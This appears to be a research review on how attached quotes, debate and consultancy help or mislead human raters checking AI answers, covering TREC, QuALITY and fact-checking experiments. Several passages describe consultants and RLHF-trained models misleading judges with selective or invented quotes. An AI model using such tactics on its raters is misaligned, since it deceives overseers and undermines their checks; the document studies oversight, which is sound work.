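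The raters were usually more lenient than the researchers. In one case, the answer named the musician John Mayer as the founder of a charity. The matching sentence in the document called the founder just "mayer", although the full name appeared later. Raters accepted the document as support, but the researchers did not, because such differences in naming may leave some doubt about whether both texts refer to the same person. How strict to be depends on the reader, since a lawyer checking a citation might want the researchers' standard and a music fan almost certainly wouldn't. The researchers marked some items as acceptable either way, so part of the gap reflects ambiguity rather than carelessness.

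Thakur and colleagues looked for errors on a larger scale, using data from the 2024 round of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations of search technology. One part of that round tested systems that retrieve passages and write answers that cite them. Raters working for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) judged answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics. Each item paired one sentence from an answer with the first passage it cited. The passages were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, so the raters were in effect judging long attached quotes.

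On 22 topics, the raters worked from scratch. On the other 14, they also saw GPT-4o's label for the same sentence and passage, and could keep or change it. An independent person later re-judged from scratch 537 of the cases in which the rater and GPT-4o had disagreed.

| | From scratch | Correcting GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Judgments | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Rater and GPT-4o gave the same label | 56% | 72.1% |
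| Kappa, calculated from the published counts | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Independent judge sided with GPT-4o | 51% of disagreements | 52% of disagreements |
| Independent judge sided with the rater | 31% of disagreements | 37% of disagreements |

In the remaining disagreements, the judge chose the third label. The paper also reports kappas for these comparisons, such as −0.03 between the judge and the raters who worked from scratch. These low values are hard to interpret because the sample includes only cases in which at least one of the two labels had to be wrong.

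The raters' typical mistake was to overlook supporting words. They marked "no support" when these words were in the middle or at the end of the passage, and sometimes when they were quite prominent. One answer described the singer Taylor Swift's relationship with Joe Jonas as age-appropriate, since both were 19. The passage gave both ages and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", yet the rater found no support. Evidently, even trained raters don't always read all of an attached passage of under 1,000 characters.

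Raters occasionally made the opposite mistake and marked "full support" for a passage that contained none. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these raters already knew the topic and relied on memory.

GPT-4o made different errors. It tended to choose "partial support" when the sentence and the passage only shared a theme, and it sometimes missed a detail at the end of a sentence and marked full support. It also confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. Overall, it gave higher support labels than the raters. In the from-scratch condition, it chose "no support" for 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the raters.

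Thakur and colleagues take the re-judging as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human raters for this task. But that conclusion rests heavily on one judge, who leaned towards higher labels. On the disputed items, the judge chose "full support" half the time, while the original raters chose "no support" 47% of the time and GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time. A lenient judge will agree more often with whichever set of labels is higher, whether or not those labels are right. The researchers also had a second language model, Llama 3.1, label the disputed items, and its labels matched GPT-4o's far more often than the raters'. But both models had the same instructions and marked about half the items as partial support, so their labels may match only because the models label in similar ways.

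These errors matter less when the goal is to rank systems. The raters and GPT-4o agreed on the order of roughly nine out of ten pairs of the 45 submitted systems, a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79. Errors on single sentences partly cancel out when a system's score averages many sentences, but that doesn't help someone who needs to know whether one particular citation is sound.

### Better judgment or anchoring

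Raters who saw GPT-4o's label agreed with it 16 points more often than raters who worked from scratch. The label may have made them more accurate, because a rater who sees "full support" may reread the passage and find a line they had overlooked, which was the raters' main problem. But raters may also have shifted their judgment towards the label, an effect called anchoring, or accepted it to save effort. The topics also differed, and the 14 in the second condition may have been easier.

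The independent judge looked only at disagreements, so nobody checked how many of the agreed labels were wrong. The disagreements are nevertheless enough to compare the raters' accuracy with GPT-4o's. Wherever the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the items on which they disagree. Taking the judge's labels as correct, GPT-4o's lead over the raters was:

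From scratch: 44% × (51% − 31%) = 8.8 points

Correcting a label: 27.9% × (52% − 37%) = 4.2 points

GPT-4o worked from the same instructions throughout. If it was equally accurate on both sets of topics, seeing its labels raised the raters' accuracy by about 4.6 points, much less than the 16-point rise in agreement. Under the same assumption, about 8 points of that rise would be agreement on right labels and the other 8 would be shared mistakes.

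Even the 4.6-point gain is uncertain. With about 330 re-judged items from one condition and 210 from the other, the 95% margin of error is about ±5.5 points, and it would be wider if errors cluster by topic. The data are compatible with anything from no gain in accuracy to a gain of 10 points. They don't show whether raters were anchored on GPT-4o's labels, but they do rule out a gain in accuracy as large as the 16-point rise from 56% to 72%.

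The raters' corrections give another reason for doubt. Thakur and colleagues suggest that raters who saw the label departed from it mainly when it was an obvious mistake. If so, an independent judge should side with the rater in most of the remaining disagreements. The judge did so in only 37% and preferred GPT-4o's original label in 52%. By this judge's standard, GPT-4o's labels were slightly more accurate before the raters changed them. A stricter judge might have reached the opposite conclusion.

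An experiment could separate the explanations by giving both groups the same items and deliberately making some of the machine labels wrong. Compared with raters who saw no label, raters who read more closely because of the label would do better on items with a right label and no worse on items with a wrong one. Anchored raters would do worse on the items with wrong labels. A project whose raters already correct machine labels can run a simpler check by giving a random sample of the items where rater and machine agreed to someone who sees neither label. If about 11% of the agreed labels are wrong, as the calculation above implies for the TREC raters assuming all the agreed from-scratch labels are right, a sample of 200 items would measure that share to within about 4 percentage points.

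## Judging answers about a long text under a time limit

When a question is about the content of one story, raters who judge whether the story supports an answer are also judging whether the answer is true. Someone who reads the full text can usually answer correctly, so experimenters can take reference labels from people with unlimited time, give other raters only a minute or two, and measure how much attached quotes make up for not having time to read the whole story.

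Most experiments of this kind draw on a collection of 6,737 multiple-choice questions that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced in *QuALITY*.

### The QuALITY questions

Three quarters of the questions are about fiction, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The rest are about magazine articles and other non-fiction. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching. The writers read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers.

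Five people then tried each question under a time limit. They had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer. Three to five others answered after reading the whole text with no time limit. The researchers used the majority answer of the writer and the untimed readers as the reference label, and dropped the 12% of questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous. They classed a question as hard if most of the timed group got it wrong, and paid writers a bonus for such questions. Half of the questions in the final collection are hard.

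The reference labels are fairly reliable. When three new people read the text without a time limit, their majority answer matched the label on 93.5% of questions, and on 89.1% of the hard ones. But the collection contains some errors, which *L-Eval* (2023) corrected or deleted when it reused 202 of the questions.

It is less clear how many of the questions people can answer from a short quote. The untimed readers thought that 81% of the hard questions and 74% of the easy ones required at least a long paragraph or two of the text, although their agreement was low (median alpha 0.12). Pang and colleagues also gave language models 300 words from each text, selected for their similarity to the correct answer. The best model scored 78.3%, about 15 points below people who had read everything, and the researchers concluded that extracts alone are not enough. But language models in 2021 were weak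 at reading comprehension, so the gap may be due more to the models than to the extracts. *L-Eval* reports that most QuALITY questions can be answered from extracted paragraphs.

### Why researchers limit the time

A rater who has read the whole story has little need for a quote, but many raters can't read everything relevant to an answer. A time limit puts ordinary adults in the same position. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, estimated that one of these stories takes 15 to 30 minutes to read and gave participants five minutes. In *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026), 39 people with 90 seconds per text read at an average of 166 words a minute. At that speed, a rater would read about 250 words in 90 seconds, or 5% of a 5,000-word story, and have to skim or search the rest.

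Under the time limit, four of Bowman and colleagues' five participants averaged 48.6% on the four-option questions, but the fifth reached 89%. The researchers excluded this person, who seemed to be an unusually fast reader, although they couldn't rule out cheating. The other four scored 76.8% when they could chat with an AI assistant that had the story in its memory. One participant's most reliable strategy was to ask the assistant for a quote containing the answer and then check it against the story. This suggests that raters find quotes useful when they are short of time. But the assistant also gave answers and explanations, so the 28-point gain doesn't show how much the quotes contributed.

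A time limit also simulates only one kind of difficulty, since these raters could all judge correctly if they had half an hour. Quotes may be more or less useful to raters who don't understand the subject, and a timed reading test can't show which.

### Ninety seconds, with and without quotes

The clearest evidence on quotes under time pressure comes from the April 2022 experiment by Parrish and colleagues. Freelance writers chose quotes, called "snippets" in the study, for both a right and a wrong answer. The judges were 194 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had scored at least 90% on a short reading test.

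Parrish and colleagues kept two of the four options for each question, the right one and a tempting wrong one. A wrong option qualified if at least three of the five people in the 45-second group had chosen it, or if more than half of the untimed readers had named it the best wrong answer. About half of the options met both criteria. They dropped questions without a suitable wrong option, so the judges faced a harder choice than two random options would have offered.

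Judges read the question and both options before starting the timer. They then had 90 seconds with the full story, followed by 30 seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. In one condition, they had only the story. In another, they also saw one to three snippets for each option. In the third, they saw the snippets and an argument of up to 500 characters for each option, written by the people who had chosen the snippets.

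| | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the wrong option met both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Accuracy where it had only fooled the 45-second group | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy where it had only tempted untimed readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Median time after starting the clock | 69 seconds | 54 seconds | 57 seconds |

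On the largest group of questions, snippets raised accuracy by 5.3 points, preventing about one error in six. They also cut the median time by 15 seconds.

The paper reports no significance test for the gain, but the gain is probably not due to chance. The published data cover 1,472 questions with three judges each, or roughly 2,200 judgments per condition for the largest group. Detecting a 5.3-point difference takes about 1,200 independent judgments per condition. Judgments by the same person are not independent, but the same people worked in all three conditions. The gain also appears in all three groups of questions.

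Snippets also improved the judges' combined verdicts. The share of questions that at least two of the three judges got right was highest with snippets alone and lowest with the story alone, and the same was true of the share that all three got right. If snippets led judges to make the same mistakes, this happened too rarely to cancel the gain.

The largest gain, 9.8 points, came on questions whose wrong option had tempted careful readers but had not fooled most hurried ones. Judges with only the story did worst on these questions, and the researchers have no compelling explanation for this. This set of questions is also smaller than the main set, so the size of the gain is less certain.

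Judges who saw arguments scored 1.6 to 4.6 points lower than judges who saw only snippets, but Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. Two arguments of the maximum length contain about 170 words, which would take a minute to read at ordinary speed, yet showing judges the arguments added only three seconds to the median time. Most judges must have skimmed the arguments or read them instead of something else.

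A survey of 91 judges fits this explanation. Those who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate in both conditions that included them, while reading or ignoring the arguments made no significant difference. Fifty-one judges said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, sometimes after finding them misleading. The judges were describing their own behavior, and those who read the snippets may simply be more diligent, so reading them may not have caused the higher accuracy.

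A writer needed about an hour to read a story and write arguments with snippets for one side of about 14 questions, or roughly four minutes per question and side. With three judges, the snippets saved 45 seconds of judging per question. Selecting quotes by hand for such a project therefore takes far more time than it saves, even allowing for the part of the hour spent on the arguments. A developer would normally have software choose the quotes, which this experiment didn't test.

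### One question from the experiment

The paper includes one complete item, about a retired space pilot named Si Pond. The question is what clearly showed his humility. The correct option is that he didn't realize he would be a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room, and the wrong one is his quaint behavior at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

The correct option came with three snippets. In one, Si sips a drink and reflects that he had dreamed of such a place while alone in his spacecraft. In another, a young woman's voice changes as she notices his space pin, and he answers her, "disconcerted by the sudden reversal". In the last, she marvels at meeting the famous Seymour Pond at a bar, and he is gratified. He tells her to call him Si.

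The wrong option also had three quotations. Two show that Si was content to retire on a small income because he didn't share other people's standards. The third mentions the gold watch and adds that he would have preferred something more tangible.

None of the six snippets answers the question outright. No snippet for the correct option names the Kudos Room or states that Si didn't expect to be recognized, so the judge has to infer this from his surprise. A judge who only matched keywords would probably choose the wrong option, because the gold watch appears in both that option and one of its snippets. A more careful judge might notice that this snippet describes no quaint behavior, and that wishing for a better present is hardly humble. The other two snippets for that option suggest modesty but have nothing to do with the banquet. The judge can spot these weaknesses fairly quickly because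 the evidence for the two options is side by side.

### Longer limits and more snippets

Parrish and colleagues tried different time limits during the writing phase, with a smaller group of judges who had passed stricter tests. They began with 60 seconds. Several judges complained that they couldn't read the arguments in that time, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the next round. In the last round, the limit was 90 seconds for half of the questions and 120 seconds for the other half.

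According to the paper's main text, judges were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90, but its appendix describes small improvements with longer limits. The differences appear too small to support a firm conclusion. Judges had also had more practice by the later rounds, so only comparisons within a round are free of that confound.

If judges with only the story benefit most from extra time, as the appendix suggests, the advantage of snippets should shrink as the limit grows. It must eventually become small, because people who read the whole story are right more than 90% of the time even with four options. The pilot doesn't show how much time that takes, since even two minutes is a small fraction of the time needed to read a story. A team whose raters have ten minutes per item can't assume that snippets will gain them five points.

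The number of snippets also influenced judges. Each additional snippet gained an option 2.8 points, so an option with three snippets gained 5.6 points over an option with one, which is as large as the whole accuracy gain in the main comparison. When judges also saw arguments, each additional snippet added 4.2 points, and every ten extra words of argument added 1.2 points.

These figures may partly reflect good judgment, since an option with three relevant passages may be better supported than an option with one. The researchers compared each option with its popularity among judges who saw only the story, which controls for the option's general appeal but not for the real value of the additional evidence. They didn't add or remove snippets at random, so the 2.8 points combine the effect of stronger evidence with the effect of an option merely looking better supported.

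### Five minutes and permission to abstain

In an October 2022 follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested whether arguments become useful when each side can answer the other. They hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments and let them add further snippets.

They also chose the judges more carefully. They hired 32 of 144 applicants on the freelancing site Upwork for a pilot and kept the 16 who performed best. They used the pilot to set a limit of five minutes per judgment. Three quarters of the good judges had needed at most 101 seconds to read the first arguments and snippets and 195 seconds to consult the story, just under five minutes in total.

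Judges answered on a seven-point slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and the three positions on each side indicated increasing confidence in that side's option. Every judge had the story and the snippets. In half of the conditions, judges also saw arguments for both options, gave a first judgment, then saw the rebuttals and gave a second.

The researchers set the bonuses so that judges would earn most by reporting their confidence honestly. Under the first scheme, a fully confident judge gained 60 cents for a right answer and lost 60 cents for a wrong one, while abstaining paid 15 cents. A judge who was 65% sure could expect 0.65 × 60 − 0.35 × 60 = 18 cents from a fully confident answer, slightly more than from abstaining. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, and some explained that they disliked appearing indecisive. The researchers therefore changed the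 bonuses so that a fully confident judge gained 45 cents for a right answer and lost 55 cents for a wrong one, while abstaining paid 20 cents. Under this second scheme, a judge who was 65% sure could expect only 10 cents from a fully confident answer, half as much as from abstaining.

| First judgment | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets, first pay scheme | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
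| Snippets and arguments, first pay scheme | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Snippets, second pay scheme | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Snippets and arguments, second pay scheme | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |

Arguments again did not help. Under the first scheme, judges who saw them were correct 2 percentage points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant, and were more often confidently wrong. The rebuttals changed little. On the second judgment, judges were correct 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with them. With at most 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of a few points, so it is better evidence that arguments have no large benefit than that they are harmless.

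The second pay scheme reduced wrong answers, but it reduced right answers more. Among judges with snippets alone, the share of wrong answers fell by 3.4 points and the share of right answers by 11.5. About 77% of their extra abstentions therefore replaced right answers, only a little below their usual accuracy of 81%, so they were not very good at recognizing which of their answers were doubtful. Judges with arguments were somewhat better at this, with about 63% of their extra abstentions replacing right answers. The two schemes applied to successive rounds, so differences between the questions may have contributed. The second scheme may still be worthwhile where a wrong label does much more damage than a missing one, or where a second rater can take over the abstentions.

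The follow-up offers no new evidence that snippets help, because every judge saw them. Parrish and colleagues said they left out a condition without snippets because their earlier experiment had already shown the benefit. The 74.8% here also isn't comparable to the 68.0% that judges reached earlier with the story alone, because the later judges were a selected group, had more than three times as long per judgment, and could abstain.

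### Quotes for both answers and quotes for one

In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges saw evidence for two competing answers, one of which had to be right. A rater who checks a model's output usually sees only one answer, with quotes that the model or its developer chose to support it. This difference could reduce the benefit of quotes or make them harmful.

If a quote makes any answer look more credible, showing quotes for both options largely cancels the effect, because a rater who tends to accept answers with evidence still has to reject one of the two. Accuracy in a choice between two options therefore mainly reflects how well raters can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. When raters see only one answer, nothing offsets their tendency to accept it because it has a quote.

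Suppose a model had chosen the gold-watch option in the space-pilot question and shown the rater only its three snippets. The snippets would be genuine and roughly on topic, but they would describe a man with modest wishes who had received a gold watch and leave out the bar. To find the better answer, the rater would have to search the story for a scene the snippets don't mention.

But the quotes in these experiments were probably more misleading than an honest model's would be. The writers had read the whole story and earned most by misleading judges. Judges gained about 5 points from snippets even though skilled people had chosen half of them to deceive. A system that selects quotes neutrally might help more, but the experiments can't show whether it would, or how often judges accept wrong answers when only one side has quotes.

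*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used a setup closer to the one-sided case. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers three minutes with a QuALITY text, two answer options, and a language model's argument for the option it had chosen. Some arguments contained quotes, not all of which were genuine. The researchers compared the model's arguments before and after it was trained to score well with a reward model. They did this with two different reward models.

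| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments, reward model trained on ratings of such arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Wrong judgments, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted, reward model trained on ratings of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

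Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the readers did worse than chance in one of the four cases and barely better in another. They had twice as long as the Mechanical Turk workers, who were wrong only 27% to 32% of the time on their main group of questions. The two sets of error rates aren't directly comparable, though, because the questions differed and Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as rejecting the model's answer. The results show that raters with the source in front of them can still accept most wrong answers when they see a persuasive case for one side. How much of that persuasion came from quotes is unclear, because every condition included an argument and the arguments differed in much more than their quotes.

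No one appears to have directly replicated the 2022 comparison between a story alone and a story with snippets. Later studies changed the task. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reused QuALITY for debates in which the judge can't read the text, and *HoT* (2025) gave people two minutes to check an AI's highlighted reasoning.

*JudgmentLens* (2026), a more recent study of long documents, compared an AI reading tool with an ordinary PDF for answering five questions about a court judgment. The 16 participants worked more efficiently with the tool. They also scored higher (8.81 out of 10 against 7.75), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). The researchers tested the tool as a whole, with no separate condition for quotes, and measured how long people took rather than stopping them after a minute or two.

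## Judging a text the rater sees only through quotes

The judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments could skim or search the story, so they could look for useful passages that the quotes left out. Other researchers hide the text and show the judge only a question, the possible answers, and excerpts chosen by a person or program. The hidden text stands in for anything an AI system has read but its rater has not.

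Quotes matter more in this set-up because they are the only part of the text the judge can see. Without them, a speaker defending a wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge couldn't notice. Omissions are also much harder to detect, because a judge who sees no evidence against an answer can't tell whether none exists or nobody has shown it.

### A few sentences in place of the passage

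*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people answer questions from a few selected sentences. The questions came from two collections of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has written passages with four answer choices per question, and DREAM has dialogues with three choices per question.

The researchers first trained a language model to answer such questions. They then assigned a separate program to each possible answer, right or wrong. The simplest version of the program tried every sentence in the passage and chose the one that made the model most confident in the assigned answer. Other versions predicted this effect or matched words instead. The rater saw the chosen sentences together, without the rest of the passage. These averaged 3.3 out of 18.2 sentences for RACE and 2.4 out of 12.2 for DREAM.

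Mechanical Turk workers gave five answers to each of 100 questions per collection.

| What the raters saw | Accuracy, RACE | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Opening sentences of the passage | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Sentences from the best competing programs | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Sentences chosen by people | 73.5% | 82.3% |
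| Full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |

With about a fifth of the text, raters got 69% of the benefit of the full passage on RACE and 81% on DREAM. On both, they were still about 9 points less accurate than with the full passage. Well-chosen sentences beat the opening sentences, a harder baseline than no text, by 11 points on RACE and 15 on DREAM.

The figures for the best programs are somewhat inflated, because Perez and colleagues tried eight versions and a different one scored highest on each collection. The eight averaged 69.8% on RACE and 77.8% on DREAM, no better than picking the sentences most similar to the question. A team that needs a quote selector should therefore test that simpler method first, although language models have improved a great deal since 2019.

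In another test, raters saw just one genuine sentence from the text, chosen to support one answer. On RACE, when one of the best programs chose a sentence to support the right answer, the share of raters choosing that answer rose from 52.5% to 74.6%. When the program defended a wrong answer, its sentence nearly doubled the share choosing that answer, from 15.8% to 31.1%.

### Debate and consultancy

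Later experiments let the people or models who choose the quotes also argue from them. In a debate, two speakers who have read the text defend different answers. In a consultancy, a single speaker defends one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer about half the time. Consultancy is closer to an ordinary AI answer with quotes attached, though most AI products are wrong less often.

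*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. The 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's student debate team, served as both speakers and judges. The questions came from the hard half of QuALITY and were about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Before the arguments began, judges in 91% of debates gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

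Each debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotes. A consultant had twice as much space, so both formats had the same total. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round carried a small score penalty. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 as the speaker.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
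|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round, out of 500 | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Share of quoted text that repeated earlier quotes | 3% | 2% | 35% | 26% |

With human speakers, debate was 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy (p = 0.04) and took a third fewer rounds. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the mix of judges differed between the two formats. After they adjusted for this, the accuracy gap was still barely significant (p = 0.049).

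Judges did better in debates than in consultancies even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8%. The advantage of debate therefore can't come from more quoted text. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges demand more evidence from a consultant because the consultant's claims are hard to trust, whereas a claim in a debate becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it.

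The two formats did not differ significantly when GPT-4 was the speaker. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human speakers and often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies in which GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human did.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, to write 16 versions of each argument. A second copy of the model picked the most persuasive version. The 21 judges, selected from 30 trained candidates, made 953 judgments on 47 hard QuALITY questions. Every session had three rounds and at most 900 words, so neither format could gain an advantage by offering more text.

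Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The difference was significant both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate. In a separate test on 24 other questions, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

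Khan and colleagues don't report the time per judgment in each format. Across the whole project, their judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, which averages more than nine minutes per judgment, or more than $5 at their wage of $35 an hour.

### Misleading a judge with genuine quotes

Both teams examined the sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. This contributed to 52% of the errors in the 2023 experiment and 74% in the 2024 one. The consultant quoted real lines that seemed to fit the wrong answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, but the consultant could reply that there was none.

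An opponent who finds the missing lines largely solves this problem by quoting them. In 46% of the wrong debate judgments in 2023 and 67% in 2024, the honest debater had chosen poor quotes or overlooked better ones. The researchers also noted that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26% of the wrong debate judgments in 2024. Judges were sometimes careless too, missing a clear argument or piece of evidence in 38% of the wrong debate judgments in 2023 and 25% in 2024.

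Over months of practice, the judges in New York learned to draw out hidden evidence by asking consultants to extend particular quotes or to quote from parts of the story that hadn't come up yet. A rater who sees a fixed set of attached quotes can't do either unless the interface allows it.

Consultancy results need some conversion before they apply to a product, because the consultants were wrong so often. Judges in the 2023 experiment were right 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer. If half the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% when the consultant was honest. Suppose that these two rates stay the same while the share of right AI answers, *p*, changes. A judge is then more accurate than someone who accepts every answer only if:

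0.88*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) > *p*

This holds when *p* is below about 0.83, that is, when the AI is wrong more than about one time in six. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the judge would score about 85%, 5 points worse than accepting everything. Judges who expected a more reliable AI would probably trust it more, so the break-even point is uncertain. But one-sided quotes that help raters check an unreliable system could easily be useless for checking a reliable one.

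Judges in human consultancies also made confident mistakes. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, and extra rounds explain at most about 0.2 of the difference. Judges in consultancies were right three quarters of the time, yet their average was below the −1 they would have scored by immediately answering "50-50".

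One-sided quoting may also become more misleading as systems improve. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge instead of people, more persuasive consultants lowered its accuracy and more persuasive debaters raised it. A smaller experiment with human judges showed a similar pattern. With weaker models, the judges were less accurate in debates, and consultants were less able to mislead them.

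Combining several judges' verdicts, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The researchers generated a new transcript for every judge, so a poor choice of quotes in one transcript didn't affect the other judges. Combining verdicts might help less with attached quotes, because all the judges would see the same quote. The researchers left open how much of the gain came from varying the transcripts and how much from correcting individual judges' mistakes.

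### Checking the quotes, and taking them away

In both experiments, software checked the wording of the quotes. The New York platform highlighted certified quotes in yellow and listed them beside the transcript in the order they appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues' software looked for an exact match in the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It showed matching quotes in green and all others in yellow.

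In a survey during the 2024 project, 13 of 16 human judges said they relied mostly on quotes when deciding, though people don't always know what persuaded them.

The 10-point advantage of debate in each experiment measures the value of having an opponent rather than the value of quotes, because speakers could quote in both formats. The 28-point gap between debate and no transcript in the 2024 experiment combines the effects of quotes, arguments and opposition, and the two figures come from different questions. Isolating the effect of quotes would have required human judges to read the same debates without them, and neither team ran that condition.

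Khan and colleagues compared quotes, arguments and both together, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy was highest when the speakers could only quote, and lower when they could also argue. It also fell when they could only argue, because those defending wrong answers could lie more easily. So for this judge, the quotes were useful and the arguments around them were partly harmful. This fits the results of Parrish and colleagues, whose human judges could see the story and gained from snippets but not from arguments. It doesn't prove that people would react the same way to a hidden text.

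The researchers also tested whether the verification marks affected model judges' decisions by relabeling one side's verified quotes as unverified in finished debates. With the original instructions, the judges believed unverified quotes about as readily as verified ones. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress verification, the judges became more accurate when the wrong side's quotes lost their marks and less accurate when the right side's did. Human raters may need similar instructions, since the meaning of a colored highlight isn't obvious.

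The 2019 sentence experiment remains the most direct evidence on how quotes alone affect human raters, because its raters saw no arguments. Its passages were short exam texts that raters could have read in full within a few minutes. None of these studies had human judges assess a hidden story with and without quotes when no arguments were provided.

### Later debates about real-world claims

Studies from 2025 and 2026 moved from fictional stories to factual claims. Jain and colleagues also used factual claims in the debate condition of their fact-checking study. Unlike judges of an unfamiliar story, judges of these claims may already have an opinion.

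*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to recruit people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19. Both groups judged claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, and the benefit was larger for those with mainstream views.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange, and chose again. The speakers were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and had no private source text. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% to 48.8%).

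These results suggest that opposition can help even when the speakers have no hidden text to quote from. But the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. After the exchange, the groups differed by 8.9 points. The percentages correspond to groups of about 92 and 80 judges, so the margin of error on that difference is roughly 15 points either way.

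## Fact-checking AI statements with quotes from the web

When a rater checks an AI answer about the real world, the evidence may be on any website, websites may contradict one another, and the rater may already have an opinion. Two experiments measured whether selected source text helps with this task. In the larger one, the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters could research each claim online. The smaller one, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared Wikipedia passages with explanations written by ChatGPT.

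### The DeepMind sentences and the model that checked them

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged one sentence at a time but could see the whole answer. In a representative example, the sentence is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", and the rest of the answer makes clear that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

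Three trained fact-checkers provided the reference labels for each sentence, and the researchers dropped any sentence that even one of them thought contained nothing to check. The raters being tested came from Prolific and had passed a screening for general competence, not for fact-checking skill. They could mark a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, but the researchers scored the last three as "inaccurate". Declining to give a verdict counted as a wrong answer.

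The fact-checking model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human-written demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on each. A search returned about five pages, each with a snippet of a couple of sentences, and the model copied the most relevant quotes from these snippets. It then explained whether each claim was accurate, citing the quotes, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran the model 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of correctly formatted runs that gave that verdict.

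The model matched the reference label on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for an individual unaided rater. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore proposed accepting the model's verdict where it was confident and having people judge only the rest. They tested rater assistance mainly on these 280 sentences.

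### Ten groups of raters

Each of the ten groups had about 72 raters, and no rater was in more than one group. One group worked unaided. Another saw the model's search queries and results, and a third saw the search results with the selected quotes. Six groups saw different combinations of the model's evidence and reasoning, its verdicts, and its confidence score. The last group saw a debate between two complete reports that argued for opposite verdicts.

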